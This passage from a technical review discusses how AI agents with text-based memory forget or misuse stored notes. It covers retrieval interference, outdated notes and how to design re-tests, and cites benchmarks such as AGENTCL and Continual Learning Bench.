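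The choice of tasks affects these comparisons. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary streams with controlled ones designed so that later tasks could reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks. The ordinary streams, which did not guarantee such reuse, hardly separated good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled streams showed clearer differences in how well the designs learned. On ordinary streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only slightly and sometimes made the agent worse. A stream of unrelated tasks is therefore a poor test of whether an agent can use its experience, though it may work well for checking whether old notes interfere with new tasks.

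### How stored text is forgotten

An agent can still get worse at an old task even if its model's weights are fixed, so that nothing can overwrite them. It may delete a useful note when it shortens its memory, fail to retrieve a note it kept when it needs it, or retrieve one that no longer applies or belongs to a different kind of task. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) lists retrieval noise, polluted memory and harmful transfer among the problems that come with a growing memory store.

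*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests an agent that repaired code over 12 rounds, with several families of tasks that kept returning. The agent stored instructions that had passed a test. One comparison isolated the effect of retrieval by keeping the stored instructions identical, with none lost from memory. Average performance was 0.713 when the agent drew on all its instructions for every task, and 0.816 when it used only those from the same family.

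Across 27 streams in random order, retrieval by family scored 0.063 higher than shared memory and 0.055 higher than an agent that never updated its memory. Updating a shared memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating it. This resembles the interference through the ink feature in the toy network, but here changing which notes the agent reads can repair the damage.

Agents can also make mistakes because they remember outdated notes. In *Continual Learning Bench*, agents often held on to early, incorrect beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. Similarly, an agent that still relies on old table names after a database migration gives worse answers, even if it has forgotten nothing. A re-test of earlier material should therefore leave out facts that have changed, or test them separately with the new answers.

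### Re-testing an agent

*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) applies the usual forgetting test to the instructions and stored experience around a fixed model. It repeats earlier tasks as learning continues and measures forgetting as the drop from the best earlier score. *Continual Learning Bench* instead counts the gain on the first problem after a change in the environment as stability, and later gains as plasticity. Its stability score therefore measures whether old experience helps in a new situation, not whether the system can still solve the old problem.

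One of its tasks comes close to a re-test on everything learned so far. The agent receives 90 radio scans and reports after each one which parts of the band are in use. The report must include channels that are currently silent, so it depends on earlier scans. The first 30 scans mostly show five channels, and the total eventually reaches 13. But the scoring counts all 13 from the start, so the score can rise as new channels appear even if the agent has forgotten some old ones.

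An agent may have saved the solutions to its training problems, so a re-test should use new problems that need the same knowledge, such as a different question about the same database table. Each re-test should also start from a copy of the agent's memory, because an agent that keeps taking notes during the test would relearn the material and carry it into later tests.

Researchers can read an agent's text notes, which makes its forgetting easier to diagnose than forgetting in weights. If the agent fails an old task, they can check whether the relevant note still exists and whether the agent retrieved it, then put the note directly into the prompt. If the agent now succeeds, the fault lies in storage or retrieval, and if it still fails, the note is inadequate or the model can't use it.

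The shuffled control also works for agents when the environment stays the same. An agent could meet the same problems in several random orders, and the run without memory could serve as a second baseline. This would help with *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, more than most agent benchmarks. Its subtasks get harder through the sequence, so a falling score could reflect their difficulty as well as forgetting. Random orders would separate the two, but they would also break up the sequences of skills that build on each other.

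Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, point out that most reported improvements to agents come from optimising an agent once, against a fixed benchmark. Some systems instead learn in stages and retest earlier tasks as part of learning. *Harness Continual Learning* tests proposed changes on a small set of earlier tasks and can reject those that lower the old scores too much. Because those tasks are used to choose which changes to keep, they no longer provide an independent measure of forgetting, so *Harness Continual Learning* reports its results on separate test problems.
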